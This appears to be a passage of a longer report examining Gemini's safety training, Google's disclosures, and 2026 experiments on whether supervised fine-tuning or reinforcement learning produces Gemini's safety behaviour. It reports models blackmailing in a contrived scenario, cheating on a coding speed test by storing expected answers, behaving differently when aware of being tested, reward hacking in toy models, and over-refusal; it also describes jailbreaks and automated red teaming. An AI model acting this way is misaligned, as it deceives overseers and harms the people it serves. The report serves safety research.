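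Google then collected requests that a model without safeguards would probably answer badly. Policy experts and engineers wrote some after seeing earlier models fail. A capable language model wrote others from a policy and seed words, which for hate speech might describe a particular group of people. Automated attacks on the model produced more.

Google then collected good replies for the model to imitate. People supplied some, and Google produced others with a recipe "loosely inspired" by Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in December 2022. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own replies according to a list of principles, so people don't have to label harmful replies one by one.

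Google used variants of its own policy text in place of Anthropic's principles, and also called them "constitutions". Each type of harm had its own constitution. On elections, for example, Google encouraged the model to take a neutral point of view. If a request were for hotwiring instructions, a language model would receive the request, a draft reply and policy text on dangerous activity, and would revise the draft to fit the policy. It could also choose between several candidate replies. The resulting reply would go into the data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

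Google described two difficulties with this work. One was over-refusal, since a reply that only cites a policy and declines is harmless but unhelpful. The other was that new kinds of harmful request keep appearing, and a quick fix for one may not cover the next. Google said it found it worthwhile to have models reason step by step about the policies, so that they worked with the policies' concepts instead of individual examples of harm. It didn't publish any of this reasoning or a measurement of how much it helped.

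Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came after SFT. Google collected people's preferences between replies to harmful requests and added them to the training data for its overall reward model, alongside judgements about qualities such as creativity and factual accuracy. As the chatbot learned to score well, Google evaluated the reward model and collected more data to improve it.

This is closer to ordinary RLHF than to Sparrow, which had a separate model for checking rules. With a shared score, as with LaMDA's single safety label, developers couldn't see which rule a reply had probably broken. But Google sometimes mentioned reward models in the plural, so it may have had a separate one for safety that it didn't describe.

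Some problems needed extra data. Local experts helped choose topics for other countries, because the groups likely to face hate speech differ between Japan and the United States, for example. Google also found that text-only safety examples didn't protect the model when a harmful request combined text with an image, so it made separate examples for those requests. This is one of the few places where Google reported that a safety method had failed.

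### One version for the app, another for developers

Google post-trained the same pretrained models in two ways, producing the Gemini Apps models for its own chatbot and the Gemini API models, which developers use through Google AI Studio and Vertex AI. Google applied the safety steps to both the API version of Ultra, the largest model, and Gemini Advanced, the chatbot service that ran on Ultra.

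The systems around the models also differed. In the app, software filtered, ranked and displayed replies. Ranking might mean choosing the best of several drafts, as Sparrow and LaMDA did, but Google didn't explain what it ranked or how. Developers got safety filters with default thresholds, and some outside testers could turn some of the filters down or off. Individual products could also have their own policies, such as extra protection for users under 18.

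Anyone who tested Gemini 1.0 through the API was therefore testing a different model from the one in the chatbot, perhaps with weaker filters. Google ran its main content-safety tests on API models without filters, to see how the models themselves behaved, and tested Gemini Advanced separately with the filters on.

### A written grader in Gemini 2.5

In its Gemini 2.5 report, Google used the 1.5 models, which it had described in a 2024 report, as the baseline for most safety comparisons. Google said the 2.0 models were much safer than 1.5 but refused too many harmless requests, so it paid more attention to over-refusal when training 2.5. It listed six kinds of content the model should not produce and two aims for how it should respond: to refuse only if no reply could meet the user's goal within the policies, and to refuse respectfully, without assuming bad intent.

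The SFT stage was much the same as before. Models and people probed Gemini for bad behaviour, and Google revised the replies using human help and recipes that it again described as loosely inspired by Constitutional AI. Google now aimed to fix needless refusals as well as policy violations. It also worked on safety during pretraining. It applied its strictest policies when filtering the data, and from 2.0 onwards it measured how easily the model could be steered towards different viewpoints and values, which it said helped with alignment later.

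The larger change was in reinforcement learning. In the 1.0 report, Google described a reward that came from models trained on human feedback. It mentioned "human-AI feedback" in a caption but didn't explain what the AI contributed. For 2.5, Google described two sources of reward. The Data Reward Model is a conventional reward model, trained on people's judgements of replies. The Critic is a language model that Google prompts to grade replies against a written rubric.

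A Critic is easier to correct than a reward model. Suppose raters comparing replies have tended to favour refusals whenever a question mentions hotwiring, even when a car owner is asking how to stop thieves. Google would have to collect new comparisons and retrain a reward model to fix this. With a Critic, it could add a sentence to the rubric saying that advice on preventing theft is fine, then regrade some old replies to check the effect. Google noted that Critics need no additional data and that it can revise the rubrics offline.

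A Critic is only as good as its rubric and the model that applies it. If that model's scores favor a confident tone, training can teach Gemini to sound confident. People's preferences have faults too, and using both signals might reduce some of the errors from each. Google didn't publish evidence on whether it does.

Sparrow's reward also combined preference and rule scores, but its rule model was trained on raters' judgements, whereas the Critic follows a prompt. OpenAI's rule-based rewards are closer to the Critic because they also used a language model with written instructions. By 2025, Google's engineers could have taken the idea from several places or come up with it themselves.

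Nor did Google disclose how it combines the two scores, which matters because of the problem in Sparrow's formula, where an appealing reply could win despite probably breaking a rule. Take two replies with invented scores from 0 to 1:

- **Reply A:** 0.9 from the Data Reward Model and 0.3 from the Critic.
- **Reply B:** 0.5 from the Data Reward Model and 0.6 from the Critic.

If Google adds the scores, A wins by 1.2 to 1.1. If it multiplies them, B wins by 0.30 to 0.27. If a Critic score below 0.5 earns no reward, B wins easily. All three designs fit Google's description of "a combination", so outsiders can't tell whether Gemini's training has Sparrow's weakness.

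### Four kinds of safety test

For Gemini 1.0, Google divided its safety tests into development evaluations, assurance evaluations, red teaming and external evaluations. They differ mainly in who runs them and what Google does with the results.

**Development evaluations** help developers improve the model. Google designs some of these tests and takes others from academic research. Developers can run them repeatedly during training, which makes a good score less convincing because they may have trained the model until it passed.

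A group outside the development team runs the assurance evaluations, usually at the end of a major stage of training, and the results go to the people who review releases. The developers get only general findings, so they can't train the model on the test prompts. But for Gemini 1.0, Google made one set of hostile text prompts in 12 languages and split it between development and assurance. The assurance prompts were new to the model but probably similar in style to the ones its developers had used, so a new kind of attack might have succeeded more often.

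Specialist teams inside Google do the **red teaming**, playing the part of attackers. For Gemini 1.0, they imagined attackers ranging from a determined person with several hours to spare and no advanced skills to someone able to fine-tune a model. Early versions were vulnerable to simple jailbreaks and helped with requests involving violence, self-harm and dangerous substances. Google said this finding had allowed it to fix the problem in later models. That is hard to reconcile with Shah's recollection that Google DeepMind didn't try to stop jailbreaks for a time, unless he meant that it did no more than fix the simple ones.

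Google recruited 164 employees in 24 countries to test Gemini Advanced, and they submitted more than 1,400 queries or conversations. Tens of thousands of other employees tried the chatbot within the first 14 hours of an internal trial.

In the external evaluations, independent groups design their own tests and write their own reports. Google gave them several weeks with a December 2023 version of Ultra, but no access to its weights or pretraining data. It kept the filters on for most of this testing to see what users would experience. In the 2.5 round, Google let the groups turn the filters down or off and paid them for their time. Google did not name the groups in either report, so readers can't look up their findings or judge their expertise.

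By Gemini 2.5, Google had automated much of its red teaming. Some copies of Gemini attack the model while others judge the results, and the attackers earn a reward for drawing out bad replies. Google gives them policies, topics in the news and past incidents. Google said the system could produce thousands of useful examples an hour, and that it uses them for both testing and training. This makes testing less independent of training, though the assurance team still keeps its own prompts. Attackers and judges built from Gemini may also share its blind spots. Google described the system as an addition to human red teaming, which should help.

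The 2.5 report gives more detail in its separate section on the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's policy on severe risks. Google reported how many problems the model solved, such as 6 of 12 hard hacking challenges, and said the results had crossed an internal warning threshold. It gave no comparable figures for how often the model failed its ordinary content-safety tests.

### Comparisons that Google did not publish

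| Item | Gemini 1.0 report | Gemini 2.5 report |
|---|---|---|
| Training procedure | Main steps | Main steps, with a new reward |
| Amount of safety training data | No | No |
| Safety policies | Broad areas and a few of about 20 harm types | Six categories and two aims for helpfulness |
| Wording of the constitutions or rubrics | No | No |
| Safety with and without a training step | No | No |
| Absolute rates of policy violations | No | Only under automated attack |
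| Team that did the safety training | A named safety lead, but no team | No |

The most serious gap is that the reports don't compare safety with and without a given training step, which would show how much each method helps. Google seems to have had at least some of this evidence for Gemini 1.0, because it wrote that it judged its safety measures partly by comparing chatbots built on the safety-trained model with "unmitigated models". It didn't report the results.

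Google published one example instead. When asked for a credible-looking web page saying that the Earth is flat, an earlier version of Bard running on PaLM 2 wrote the page. Gemini called the idea "ethically questionable", pointed the user to scientific sources and explained how to label a satirical page. The two chatbots used different pretrained models, so the example can't show what the safety training contributed. Gemini's reply may also be less helpful than Google claimed. Google later said it had trained Gemini 2.5 to lecture people less.

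For factual accuracy, Google did publish a proper comparison. It tested the API version of Gemini Pro with and without the training meant to make it more accurate:

| Measure | Without the training | After all post-training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Replies with factual errors | 6.7% | 3.8% |
| Answers properly based on the given source | 40.2% | 60.0% |
| Unanswerable questions handled correctly | 0% | 69.3% |

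The error rate fell by about 43%, which Google rounded up to half. The confidence intervals for the first two rows don't overlap, so the improvements are unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison measures all of the accuracy training together and doesn't separate SFT from RLHF, but it is far more informative than a list of steps. A similar table for safety would have shown much of what Google's safety training achieved.

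For Gemini 2.5, Google mostly reported changes from one generation to the next, which are hard to interpret. It reported that English policy violations fell 8.2% from 1.5 Flash to 2.5 Flash, but didn't specify whether this was a relative fall or percentage points. If 1.5 Flash had violated the policies on 200 of 1,000 prompts, 2.5 Flash would have violated them on about 184 if the fall was relative, or 118 if it was in percentage points. Comparisons between generations also combine the effects of safety training with those of every other change to the model.

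The automated attacks produced absolute rates, such as 24.3% for 2.5 Pro on dangerous content. But those attackers learn from their successes, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. Google also warned that results from its main automated tests weren't comparable with those in earlier reports, because it had updated the tests.

### Reports that cover several versions

It isn't always clear which model a result belongs to or when Google made it public. The 1.0 report is dated 2023, but in its current text Google describes the chatbot as "formerly known as Bard", a name it dropped in February 2024. Google must have revised the report after it began running Bard on Gemini Pro in December 2023. Readers of the current text can't tell which safety details were available to people using the chatbot in those first two months.

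The Gemini 2.5 report dates from June 2025 and combines results from several months. Google tested a preview of 2.5 Pro labelled 03-25 for stealth and situational awareness. The outside groups tested a preview labelled 05-06, and Google stated that they did not test the final version. Google did not have the smaller Flash models tested externally, because it reserves external testing for its most capable models. By the time the report came out, developers had already been using preview versions of some of the models for weeks.

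Google changes its models often and outside testers need time, so there are practical reasons to have them test a preview. Early testing can also be more useful, because Google can still act on the results. But a company can fix one fault and introduce another between a preview and the final release, and readers have only Google's internal tests to rule that out.

### Where Sparrow appears in the citations

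According to the 1.0 report, Google followed the Sparrow paper's set-up for measuring stereotypes with three tests, Winogender, Winobias and BBQ. This is a documented but modest contribution of Sparrow research to Gemini's development. Other researchers had created the tests, and Google noted that capable models were already scoring close to 99% on most of them. Google reported that Gemini's average BBQ score stayed "close to zero", which could also describe Sparrow's score of 0.10.

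Other DeepMind and Google papers play various parts in the 1.0 report:

- **GopherCite**, DeepMind's system for quoting evidence, is a comparison. Google wanted Gemini to be able to produce detailed citations "akin to" GopherCite's, but didn't say that it had used the same training.
- **LaMDA** appears beside Constitutional AI as an example of balancing aims such as safety and creativity.
- **Chinchilla**, the model underneath Sparrow, had a more direct influence. Google used the method in the Chinchilla paper to decide how much text to train its largest models on. This concerns pretraining and has nothing to do with safety.
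- **DeepMind's survey of risks from language models**, which LaMDA's developers had also consulted, helped Google decide which harms to assess.

For the training itself, Google credited RLHF to an Anthropic paper and cited OpenAI's InstructGPT among its sources for SFT.

Sparrow's absence from the training section suggests that Google did not build the safety training on Sparrow's rule model, since this would have been the natural place to mention it. This is better evidence than Google's silence about Bard, because here Google was describing its methods and naming sources for them. Google also knew the Sparrow paper, which it cited elsewhere in the report, and Sparrow's first author was the lead for human data. But reports like this usually cite a paper or two for each idea and leave out what the staff learned from their own earlier projects. Sparrow could have influenced how Google instructed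 its raters, for instance, without anyone thinking it needed a citation.

Google didn't cite the Sparrow paper in the Gemini 2.5 report, but it did cite an earlier paper, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), as one of three sources on automated red teaming. Four of that paper's nine authors, including Glaese and Irving, also worked on Sparrow. Google's system also uses language models to red-team language models, and the citation connects it to that earlier work, but the other two sources are from 2024 and Google didn't say what it took from each.

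Google was more specific about other research. It used hacking challenges from a 2024 DeepMind paper on dangerous capabilities, and tests from a 2025 paper on stealth and situational awareness. It also said it added adversarial training to Gemini 2.5 to protect the model from malicious instructions hidden in emails and other documents, and referred readers to its own paper for the details. It gave no comparable account of the training that makes Gemini refuse harmful requests.

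### Stanford's questions and Google's answers

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) regularly grades AI companies on how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave companies an average of about 41 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. It ranked Google in the middle, with Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Its researchers suggested that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. They also found that companies scored considerably higher if they put more work into their answers, so the index partly measures effort.

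Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* contains Google's answers about Gemini 2.5 Pro and the grade for each. Google's disclosures follow a similar pattern to those in the technical reports. It earned points for listing its training stages, explaining the purpose of each, and naming its safety measures and the risks it considered. It earned none for disclosing the size of its training data, the instructions it gave the people who produced data, or how its staff were organised. It scored 5 on the 20 questions about data.

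The question about the effect of safety measures matters most here. To get the point, a company had to publish risk results from before and after applying its safety measures. Google referred to the results in its technical report, but the graders gave it zero because those results compare model versions, "but not with/without post-training mitigations". Google also did not get the point for risk testing. The graders accepted its Frontier Safety Framework results but found no precise figures for each of the six kinds of harmful content. They didn't mention late publication.

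The index gives a company points for disclosing information, regardless of whether its methods work. Google got full credit for naming SFT and reinforcement learning as safety measures, though almost any developer could give the same answer. The zeros are more useful for tracing research into Gemini, because they show which details Google left out, and those details would distinguish one method from another.

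### Reasons for keeping the details private

Google's main argument is about security. It told Stanford CRFM that detailed information about training data could help attackers reconstruct or tamper with the data. This concern is reasonable, because people who knew which websites Google relied on could plant misleading text there. Publishing the hostile prompts used in assurance tests would also spoil them as tests, because they could end up in a later model's training data. The exact wording of a Critic's rubric might show attackers which harmful replies would get past it.

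Google also wants to protect trade secrets. It said that computing power figures, combined with other details, could reveal its approach to competitors. Safety training has commercial value because a chatbot that avoids serious harm without refusing harmless requests is a better product. A company that had spent years working out how to combine a reward model with a Critic might reasonably want to keep the method secret.

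Shah would prefer independent audits to fuller public reports. An auditor could see the prompts, rubrics and failure rates without exposing them to attackers or competitors. The outside groups that tested 2.5 Pro examined the model's behaviour, not Google's records of how it trained the model.

Google's arguments for secrecy are much stronger for some details than for others. Stanford asked for the size of the training data to only one significant figure, which would be little help to someone planning an attack. Google said it does not disclose this. It also gave no specific reason for withholding safety results with and without post-training, and pointed instead to the comparisons between versions.

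A summary of such results needn't contain any prompts, rubrics or data sources, but it could still help competitors and attackers. Competitors would learn where to spend their money if it showed that most of the protection came from one training stage, and attackers would know to target the filters if it showed that the model relied heavily on them. But Google accepted a similar commercial risk when it published how much its accuracy training helped Gemini Pro, and OpenAI published results for its rule-based rewards beside those for a model trained on human feedback. Google could at least release the same kind of figures for models it has retired, which would be less useful to competitors and attackers.

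## Experiments on which training stage makes Gemini safe

Google's technical reports list the steps in Gemini's safety training but don't show how much each one contributes. In June 2026, Google DeepMind researchers published two experiments that partly address this, using pretrained-only versions of Gemini that outsiders can't get. In one, Gemini models whose training stopped after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) scored about the same on safety tests as the production models. In the other, deleting the training examples most closely linked to an unwanted behaviour barely reduced it, while swapping in another model's answers removed it.

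Josh Engels posted both as informal updates from the laboratory's Language Model Interpretability team. Shah and Farquhar listed them in July under Deep Alignment, the area where researchers try to get their methods into Gemini.

### Gemini without its later training

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that received only pretraining and SFT. The SFT-only versions were trained on Gemini's own mixture of SFT data, without reinforcement learning or any other stage that normally follows. If Gemini learns to refuse dangerous requests mainly through reinforcement learning, the SFT-only models should refuse far fewer of them than the production models.

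One set of tests used alignment dilemmas, which are situations with a right and a wrong decision. The dilemmas were adapted from Petri, an automated auditing tool, and each fitted into a single prompt. An autorater, a language model acting as grader, judged how often Gemini chose wrongly and how often it seemed to know it was being tested. The researchers also ran ODCV, a published benchmark that tests whether AI agents break rules to reach a target.

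Another pair of tests measured ordinary chatbot safety: how often the models gave unsafe replies to harmful requests, and their rate of over-refusal.

In the coding test, the model had to make a program run faster while working in an isolated environment through Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding tool. A script timed the program. The model couldn't edit the file containing that script, but it could still cheat in other ways, such as storing the expected answers instead of computing them. An autorater measured the share of attempts in which the model cheated.

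Finally, the researchers took 50,000 random prompts from free users of AI Studio, Google's site for developers, anonymised them, removed personal information, and ran the models on them. Autoraters checked the replies and the models' written reasoning for unwanted behaviour.

The SFT-only and production scores were "remarkably similar" across the tests, which the researchers had not expected. They concluded that pretraining and SFT together produce most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour, and that the later stages contribute little.

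This is fairly convincing because the scores were similar on refusals, dilemmas and cheating, in both Pro and Flash. Coincidence could explain a match on one benchmark, but probably not on all of these. The similar rates of test awareness also support the finding, because Gemini can behave differently when it recognises a test. Shah and Farquhar reported that it had sometimes behaved worse when it did, apparently because it interpreted the test as one of strategic skill.

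The user prompts are weaker evidence than one might expect from their number. Google DeepMind warned that many of the autoraters' positive results were probably false. Suppose an autorater wrongly flags 1% of all replies, and the true rate of some bad behaviour is 0.1% in one model and 0.2% in the other. Out of 50,000 replies each, it would flag about 550 from the first model and 600 from the second. That gap of 50 could easily be due to chance, even though the second model misbehaves twice as often.

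### Pretraining or SFT?

The study's title credits SFT, but the experiment can't separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining because the researchers reported no scores for the pretrained-only models. A reader asked how much each stage contributed. Suppose the SFT-only and production models both gave unsafe replies to 5% of harmful requests. SFT would account for nearly all of the safety if the pretrained-only model's rate were 40%, but pretraining would account for most of it if that rate were 8%.

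A pretrained-only model is awkward to test, but it can be done, as Sparrow's researchers showed with their prompted Chinchilla. More recently, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested OLMo 3, an openly documented family of models, at each stage of training. Its developers trained one branch, Instruct, to answer directly and another, Think, to reason at length first. These are the shares of harmful requests to which the 7-billion-parameter versions gave an unsafe final answer on two safety benchmarks:

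| Version of OLMo 3 | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pretrained only | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after all training | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after all training | 7.6% | 15.3% |

SFT accounts for nearly all of the safety improvement in OLMo. On SORRY-Bench, it removed more than 90% of the Instruct branch's unsafe answers. If Gemini is similar, the title of Google DeepMind's study is right.

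The later stages did affect OLMo, however, often for the worse. The Instruct branch's unsafe answers on AILuminate doubled between SFT and the finished model. Unsafe answers became more common in both branches after direct preference optimisation, a stage between SFT and reinforcement learning that trains a model on choices between replies without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning then lowered the SORRY-Bench rates. A developer who tested only the SFT version would have been too optimistic about the finished model.

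Pretraining can also matter more than it did in OLMo if developers choose the data with alignment in mind. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied how much text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI a model read during pretraining. Adding more text about good behaviour cut the model's misalignment score, a measure of how often it chose actions its developers would not want, from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened this effect but didn't eliminate it. Google filters Gemini's pretraining data for safety, so some of the safety that seems to come from SFT could come from pretraining.

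Google DeepMind ran a filtering experiment that started from one pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash and changed only the SFT answers. Two of the three traits it studied, blackmail and doubts about the date, appeared or disappeared depending on those answers, so SFT directly affects them. Neither trait involves refusing dangerous requests, so the experiment doesn't settle how Gemini learns to do that.

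### What reinforcement learning might have done

One reader suggested, more bluntly, that Google's post-training team may be "just bad at safety RL". On this view, the experiment shows that Gemini's reinforcement learning is weak but provides little evidence about what the method can do. The reader compared Gemini's personality to that of Sydney, Microsoft's erratic early Bing chatbot, as an example of poor safety training. Another reply noted that the blogger Gwern had suggested Sydney received no reinforcement learning. Both comments are guesses about private training, so the comparison doesn't help much.

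*Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025) offers better support for the objection. It trained a model that handles text and images to reflect on its answers and revise them according to a safety policy, then tested it on three kinds of jailbreak. The model's average safety rate rose from 43.9% to 90.2% with SFT alone and to 81.6% with reinforcement learning alone. On one of the attacks, SFT alone reached 90.5% and the two together reached 97.0%, so reinforcement learning removed about two-thirds of the failures left after SFT.

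Adding rule scores to Sparrow's reward had also reduced violations, which supports the same conclusion. The Gemini finding therefore concerns what Google did with two particular models.

The later training could also have had an effect even if the scores are similar. Gemini's reinforcement learning includes capability training, on coding and other difficult tasks, and whatever safety training Google gives it. The capability training might make Gemini more willing to cheat while the safety training makes it less willing, leaving the score about the same. In that case, removing the safety training would make the production model noticeably less safe. To find out, Google DeepMind would need to test a third version of Gemini that had the capability training but not the safety training.

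The tests might also have missed changes caused by reinforcement learning. A single-prompt dilemma doesn't test how a model behaves after hours of work on a task, and many researchers expect this training to have its worst effects on long tasks. Geodesic Research, an AI safety organisation in Cambridge, England, says long-horizon reinforcement learning for capabilities may be the most critical source of misalignment, and warns that the damage may be hard to undo. The Google DeepMind team has built simple agents that look for differences between two models. Running them on the SFT-only and production Geminis would be a good way to look for changes that nobody had thought to test for.

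One reader asked whether the researchers had used exactly the same SFT data and settings as the production team. This matters less than it might seem, since a mismatch would be more likely to make the scores differ than agree. Another asked how broadly the researchers defined SFT. For example, a developer can give a model detailed instructions, collect its replies, and then train a new model to produce the same replies without the instructions. This counts as SFT because the new model imitates examples, but the good behaviour comes from the instructions. So even if we know that SFT made Gemini safe, we don't know how Google produced the safe examples.

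### A good start may not last

Edward James Young and colleagues at Geodesic are comparing ways to train a model before reinforcement learning so that it doesn't later learn to chase rewards at the expense of what its developers intended. The Geodesic post *Why study alignment interventions on pre-RL checkpoints?* (July 2026) links to the Gemini study.

A simple model in Geodesic Research's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* shows why the starting point could matter. The model chooses among several actions, and each action has a number, its logit, that determines how likely the model is to choose it. On average, one step of training changes the logit of action *i* by

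learning rate × pᵢ × (rᵢ − average reward),

where pᵢ is the current probability of the action and rᵢ is its reward. Actions that are already common get larger updates because the model tries them more often.

Suppose a model completes a coding task calmly 30% of the time, completes it while expressing distress 10% of the time, and fails the other 60%. Completing the task earns 1 and failing earns 0, so the average reward is 0.4. With a learning rate of 1, the logit for calm success rises by 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.18, and the logit for distressed success by 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.06. The ratio between them grows from 3 to about 3.4 in one step, even though both earn the same reward. If distressed success had been more common than calm success at the start, training would have widened the gap in favor of distress instead.

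This would make SFT important even if reinforcement learning later changed the model a great deal, because SFT would determine which habits got amplified. However, Geodesic also modelled a task that an honest attempt solves 80% of the time and a cheat solves every time. A model that rarely cheated at first learned the honest method, but with enough further training it switched to cheating, because cheating earned more reward. Geodesic stresses that these are toy models and don't prove that large language models behave the same way. They do suggest caution about the Gemini result, since a longer period of reinforcement learning could undo habits that survived a shorter one.

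### Three traits that filtering didn't remove

Google DeepMind reported in the other June study, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, that deleting the SFT examples that display a bad habit is often a surprisingly poor way to remove it. This is the obvious method to try if SFT gives Gemini its habits. The researchers investigated three traits that Gemini had after SFT and some other models lacked.

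The first was **date confusion**. Gemini sometimes doubted, in its reasoning or its reply, that the year was 2026. The researchers gave it 800 prompts asking it to summarise documents dated 2026, and an autorater counted how often it expressed doubt. To test for **blackmail**, they used a modified version of a highly contrived scenario in which an AI agent could blackmail someone. To measure **negative emotion**, they repeatedly told Gemini that its answers were wrong, and an autorater scored the intensity of its reaction from 0 to 10.

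The researchers compared Gemini 3 Flash with OLMo 3, which showed none of these traits after its SFT. The two models differ in their pretraining, their SFT prompts and the answers to those prompts. Combining parts of the two training processes let the researchers see which part each trait came from.

The researchers took 10,000 random prompts from OLMo's SFT data and prepared four sets of answers to those same prompts. The first was the set OLMo had learned from, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the other three. A model that writes answers for another to imitate is a **teacher**, and the model that learns from them is its **student**. The student was always the pretrained-only version of Gemini 3 Flash.

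Whether Flash showed date confusion and blackmail depended on its teacher. It showed both traits when it learned from Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers but not when it learned from OLMo's data, although the prompts were the same. With Kimi and GLM as teachers, the student's score also generally rose or fell with the teacher's, which makes it less likely that the result was due to some peculiarity of OLMo's answers.

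The students doubted the date less often than their teachers did, though, and committed blackmail more often. An unwanted trait can therefore become stronger as it passes from one model to the next, so testing the teacher isn't enough to predict the student's behaviour.

### Replacing 734 answers

The researchers then mixed the two sets of answers, choosing at random between a Gemini answer and an OLMo answer for each prompt. Date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share. This could have meant that every Gemini answer contributed a little, so they tried choosing the answers by topic.

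An autorater found 734 prompts, about 7% of the total, for which Gemini's or OLMo's answer mentioned a date. The researchers trained Flash on four different mixtures:

| Answers to the 734 date prompts | Answers to the other 9,266 | Date confusion in Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | OLMo's | Present |
| Deleted | OLMo's | Almost the same as with OLMo's answers throughout |
| OLMo's | Gemini's | Absent |
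| Deleted | Gemini's | Almost the same as with Gemini's answers throughout |

The first row shows that Gemini's answers to the date prompts were enough to produce the trait, even when more than nine-tenths of the answers came from OLMo's data. The third shows that replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts was enough to prevent it. The last row shows that Flash still doubted the date when the 734 prompts were deleted, even though this also removed Gemini's answers to them.

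Unlike deletion, replacement adds better examples. After deletion, Flash still had 9,266 answers written by Gemini, but none showed it how to treat a date, so it apparently did something close to what Gemini would have done. After replacement, it had hundreds of answers from models that mentioned dates without making an issue of them.

A company trying to stop its chatbot from giving medical advice might run into the same problem. If it deleted every answer that contains a diagnosis, the remaining answers would still come from a model that tends to sound like a doctor. Adding examples that discuss symptoms without diagnosing anyone would give the student model a different behavior to learn. Google DeepMind hasn't tested this case, but its results give a reason to try replacement first.

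### Blackmail and negative emotion

Blackmail followed a similar pattern with a different set of prompts. For 540 prompts, Gemini's or OLMo's answer involved playing a role. Training on Gemini's answers to these prompts and OLMo's answers to the rest produced blackmail, and doing the reverse prevented it. As before, deleting the prompts made almost no difference. The researchers think Gemini tends to treat the blackmail scenario as fiction and play its part, so a student that learns to role-play the way Gemini does also learns to blackmail.

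That explanation is probably incomplete, because almost every set of Gemini answers the researchers tried had some effect on blackmail. The most striking result came from 89 prompts in WildGuardMix, a collection of safety examples, that Gemini or OLMo had refused to answer. Blackmail increased when the training data used Gemini's answers to these prompts and OLMo's to everything else, even though the 89 prompts made up less than 1% of the data. So examples meant to teach a model to refuse harmful requests can make it behave worse in an unrelated situation, depending on which model wrote the answers. However, the blackmail results were noisier than the date confusion results, and the researchers called all their results preliminary.

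OLMo also isn't an ideal comparison for blackmail, because it may not have been capable enough. Its reasoning almost never showed that it had noticed the opportunity. Flash noticed it more often, even after learning from OLMo's data, but was less likely to act on it than after learning from any other teacher. The teacher's answers therefore seem to have changed Flash's tendency to act on the opportunity, as well as how often it noticed it.

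Negative emotion behaved differently, falling when the researchers switched from Gemini's prompts to OLMo's but hardly depending on which teacher wrote the answers. The cause could be something in Gemini's prompts, frustrated answers that only those prompts provoke, or both. Pretraining also seems to matter, since Flash showed more negative emotion than OLMo after learning from the same OLMo data. The researchers did not pursue this trait further, so the study offers little guidance on how to make Gemini less distressed when users criticise it.

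### Which explanations survived

The researchers started with seven possible reasons why filtering fails. The results count against several of them, at least for date confusion and blackmail.

- **Pretraining fixes the trait**, so that no SFT data could remove it. This can't be right for these two traits, because the same pretrained Flash lost them when it learned from OLMo's answers.
- **The prompts are to blame**, either because they leave some behaviour unspecified or because certain prompts push a model in odd directions whatever the answers. Both versions fail here, since changing the answers changed the traits while the prompts stayed the same. They remain possible for negative emotion.
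- **Subliminal learning** is an effect in which a student picks up its teacher's traits from completely unrelated data. It occurs when the two models start from the same initial weights. Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not, yet the traits still passed between them.
- **The model recognises itself as Gemini**, and takes on everything it read about Gemini during pretraining. The simplest form of this idea predicts that the three traits would rise and fall together, which they didn't.

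Two explanations remained. One is ordinary generalisation. Filters catch obvious examples of a trait but miss mild ones, and the student generalises from the mild ones to more extreme situations. For example, a filter for date confusion might miss a reply that only calls a date "apparent".

The other possible explanation is that the student works out what sort of assistant would have written all of its training answers, and then behaves like that assistant everywhere. It could then learn to blackmail without seeing an example, if the rest of the data suggests an assistant that would do it. Date confusion rose smoothly as Gemini's share of the answers grew, which mildly supports this idea but also fits ordinary generalisation. The researchers could not tell the two explanations apart, and still don't know which features of the remaining answers carry the traits.

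A more sensitive filter should help if mild examples are the problem. But if the student model is inferring a whole character, even a perfect filter could fail, because the remaining answers would still have come from that character.

### Changing Gemini through its teacher

Google DeepMind's researchers concluded that SFT is an especially good stage at which to intervene in Gemini, and they plan to do so. This is encouraging for safety researchers because Shah considers training data one of the easier things to get Gemini's developers to add. The laboratory has since tried one version of this by training models on synthetic documents that describe good behaviour.

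The filtering study suggests that the teacher may be an even better target than the data. Once a teacher has a good trait, perhaps from reinforcement learning, its students can acquire it by imitation. One successful use of a safety method could then affect several generations of Gemini. Bad traits can last just as long, and developers who delete the obvious examples may wrongly think they have removed the traits.

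Inheritance also complicates the finding that reinforcement learning adds little. If a teacher had been through reinforcement learning before it wrote Gemini's SFT answers, some of the benefit of that training would appear in the SFT-only model and look like an effect of SFT. Sparrow's methods could in principle have reached Gemini this way. Researchers would have trained one model against a set of rules and used its answers to train the next, whose developers would not have used a rule model themselves. There is no evidence that this happened, but a method's absence from Gemini's current training doesn't rule out an influence through an earlier model.

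The experiments don't yet show how well replacement would work on Gemini's real training data, because the mixing experiments used only 10,000 prompts, all from OLMo. The most useful next test would keep Gemini's own SFT prompts and change the teacher model, which Google DeepMind says it is interested in trying. The change would also have to preserve Gemini's other abilities, since answers from a weaker model might fix the date confusion but make Gemini worse at mathematics.

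Other developers also can't assume that their models work the same way. Google DeepMind limited its claim about SFT to Gemini, and the OLMo results show that later stages can make a model less safe. Even the same SFT data can affect models differently. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), researchers fine-tuned IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny and a model derived from DeepSeek R1 on the same safety examples. Granite was safer at first, but the DeepSeek-based model improved more and ended up safer than Granite. The researchers attribute this to the examples being better suited to models descended from DeepSeek.

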